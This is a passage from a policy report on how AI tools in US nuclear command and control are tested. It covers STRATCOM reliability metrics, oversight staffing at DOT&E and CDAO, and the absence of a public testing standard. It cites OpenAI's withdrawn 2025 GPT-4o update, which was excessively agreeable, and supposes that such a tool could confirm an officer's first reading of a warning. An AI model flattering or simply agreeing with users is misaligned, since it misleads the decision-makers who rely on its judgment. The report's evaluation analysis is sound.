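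Testers could respond by removing the exercise labels and making the simulated data look real. After NORAD's false alarm of November 1979, however, they would want to run such a simulation only on a separate copy of the system, and they would then have to make sure the copy behaves like the original.

### When the software changes

Test results apply to the version testers examined. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the tests before release had generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for excessive agreement.

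The same change in a nuclear command could make a tool more likely to confirm an officer's first impression of a warning, and rerunning the old benchmarks might not reveal this. Each new version would need another round of operator trials and another year of silent operation, which the command would never complete if the supplier updated the model every three months.

An AI tool can also become less reliable without an update if the data it receives change. For example, a rival might introduce a missile with a different heat signature, or the military might replace a satellite. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists that February, recommends testing for this kind of drift. Participants at the meeting also favoured repeated testing with engineers and operators, and wanted evaluators to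 judge people and AI as a team. They described current models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so a high average score could hide a serious weakness.

### Tools that arrive by another route

Some of the software that influences nuclear decisions may never be tested for nuclear use, because the military bought it for other work. *On the Precipice*, the Federation of American Scientists paper on modernising NC3, gives two examples. A Pentagon initiative called CJADC2 aims to connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces, and the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System uses AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it. Both are for conventional operations, but the paper describes their tools as relevant to nuclear command.

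General-purpose AI is spreading faster. CDAO has launched GenAI.mil, which offers generative AI tools to all of the department's military, civilian and contract staff. The Pentagon claimed a 1,775% increase in AI use, although adoption was still under 50% (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). In October 2026 the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised staff their own accounts on the Maven Smart System (The Vanguard USA, *GAO*). None of this shows that the tools' output reaches nuclear advisers, but more people could now pass it on to them.

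The 2026 meeting's organisers propose that a support tool should not move into a more dangerous role without new review, testing and authorisation. This would work when a commander formally adopts the tool for a new task, but it would miss an analyst who pastes a paragraph from an approved chatbot into a report that later reaches STRATCOM. To catch that, reviewers would have to trace important claims in the nuclear briefing back to their sources, as well as examine new purchases.

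### What Strategic Command measures

The United States already has a system for testing its nuclear forces. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a June 2020 STRATCOM instruction that the Nautilus Institute, the research organisation Hayes directs, obtained through a freedom of information request.

Under the instruction, the armed services must estimate the probability that a warhead will detonate at its target, leaving aside enemy action, and how accurately it will land. They must also estimate the reliability of command and control procedures, which is the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and do everything necessary to carry it out. Where feasible, a flight test begins with an exercise order, so that the test covers the whole sequence from sending the order to releasing the weapon.

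The measurement starts only when somebody transmits the order, after warning, assessment and advice have taken place. If an AI error led a president to order a strike and the crews carried it out promptly, this measure would count that as a success. Hayes similarly objects that STRATCOM's calculations assume a valid order, so they give little information about whether weapons would never be used without one.

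Even the figures for "always" are incomplete, because STRATCOM leaves the crew's reliability out of its estimate of weapon reliability. Hayes gives the example of a missile that works 90% of the time and a crew that receives and carries out an order 85% of the time. Together they would succeed 76.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.85).

Under the same instruction, 99% connectivity on the radio link between airborne command posts and missile launch facilities is fully satisfactory, and anything below 96% is unacceptable. These standards may be reasonable for a link with backups, but they allow failure rates far above the proposed ceiling. The Air Force also simulates Minuteman launches twice a year, stopping just short of firing. If each simulation counted as one trial, 20 years without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below 7.5%.

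Much of the important detail is classified, including how many tests the services must run, the confidence levels they must reach, how much deterioration causes concern, and the test results, so outsiders cannot judge whether the testing is adequate.

The instruction has no measures designed for AI. Hayes wants STRATCOM to add measures of false and missed detection rates, resistance to manipulated inputs, the time people take to work with the software, and failures that could affect missiles, submarines and bombers at the same time. He also finds it unclear how soon the services must repeat their tests after a major change to the communications network. STRATCOM may have revised the instruction since 2020.

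Hayes fears that precise figures could give a president false confidence that a nuclear war can be controlled. He cites Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, who argued in 1987 that estimates of how communications would perform during a nuclear attack depend on too many uncertain assumptions for a single probability to mean much. Hayes does not show that the figures have influenced a president, but his criticism is relevant to AI because a tool could score well in peacetime tests and then lose half its sensors in the first minutes of a war.

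Under the existing system, the services must run enough tests each year to detect a set amount of deterioration from the previous year's results. A similar rule would be worth adopting for AI, and could require a comparison with the previous version after every update.

### Who could do the testing

No single Pentagon office clearly has authority to test AI across the whole decision chain. The armed services test their own nuclear systems under STRATCOM's instruction. STRATCOM's commander leads the NC3 enterprise, but *On the Precipice* argues that too many responsibilities remain divided among other organisations. CDAO is responsible for AI assurance, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently oversees tests of major weapons programmes.

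DOT&E has lost much of its staff. In May 2025 defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian posts to 30, arguing that some of its work was redundant, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). It then had 126 authorised civilian posts, 82 of them filled. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) puts its staffing at 45 positions in September 2025.

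The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of the dropped programmes had finished testing or been cancelled, so the cuts to the office do not explain the whole drop. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110 active programmes on a faster route to deployment. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The report identified a risk that faulty systems would reach the forces, but no case in which one had.

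Nuclear command raises a further difficulty because so much of it is classified. GAO asked whether Congress needs to require DOT&E to oversee classified and fast-track programmes, and whether the office needs more secure workspace. Public scrutiny has also become harder because DOT&E removed its annual reports from open access in 2026 (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). An official said that adversaries could use AI to find American weaknesses in the reports.

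CDAO's Responsible AI Division is also short of staff. It had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The Vanguard USA reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April. The Pentagon agreed that it should address the division's staffing needs, but officials did not expect to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. CDAO may have testers in other divisions, so these figures do not measure its whole capacity.

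The reorganisation moved CDAO from directly under the deputy defence secretary to the department's research and engineering branch. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move helped the office deliver AI faster. That may be useful, but under the Federation of American Scientists' framework the same office would also have to decide when a nuclear tool was not ready.

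### Whether a standard exists

The 30 people at the February 2025 workshop included officials from the executive branch and Congress. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to expand AI in NC3, and no agreed US guidance for comparing AI with other changes that might achieve the same benefit. For example, a command that wanted to give the president more time could compare a faster warning tool with a policy of waiting longer before launching.

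A year later, the Federation of American Scientists was still calling for a dedicated testing regime for nuclear-related AI. It warned Congress and the executive branch not to assume that general AI standards would be strict enough. The assessment framework in the fiscal 2026 defence act is one such standard.

No public standard for testing AI in American nuclear command appears to exist. A secret standard could have existed, but participants might not have been free to mention it because the workshop was unclassified. Fail-safe reviews might also examine AI, but a periodic review does not set the requirements a tool must meet before anyone installs it. Without agreed passing criteria, two offices could see the same test results and disagree about whether to use the tool.
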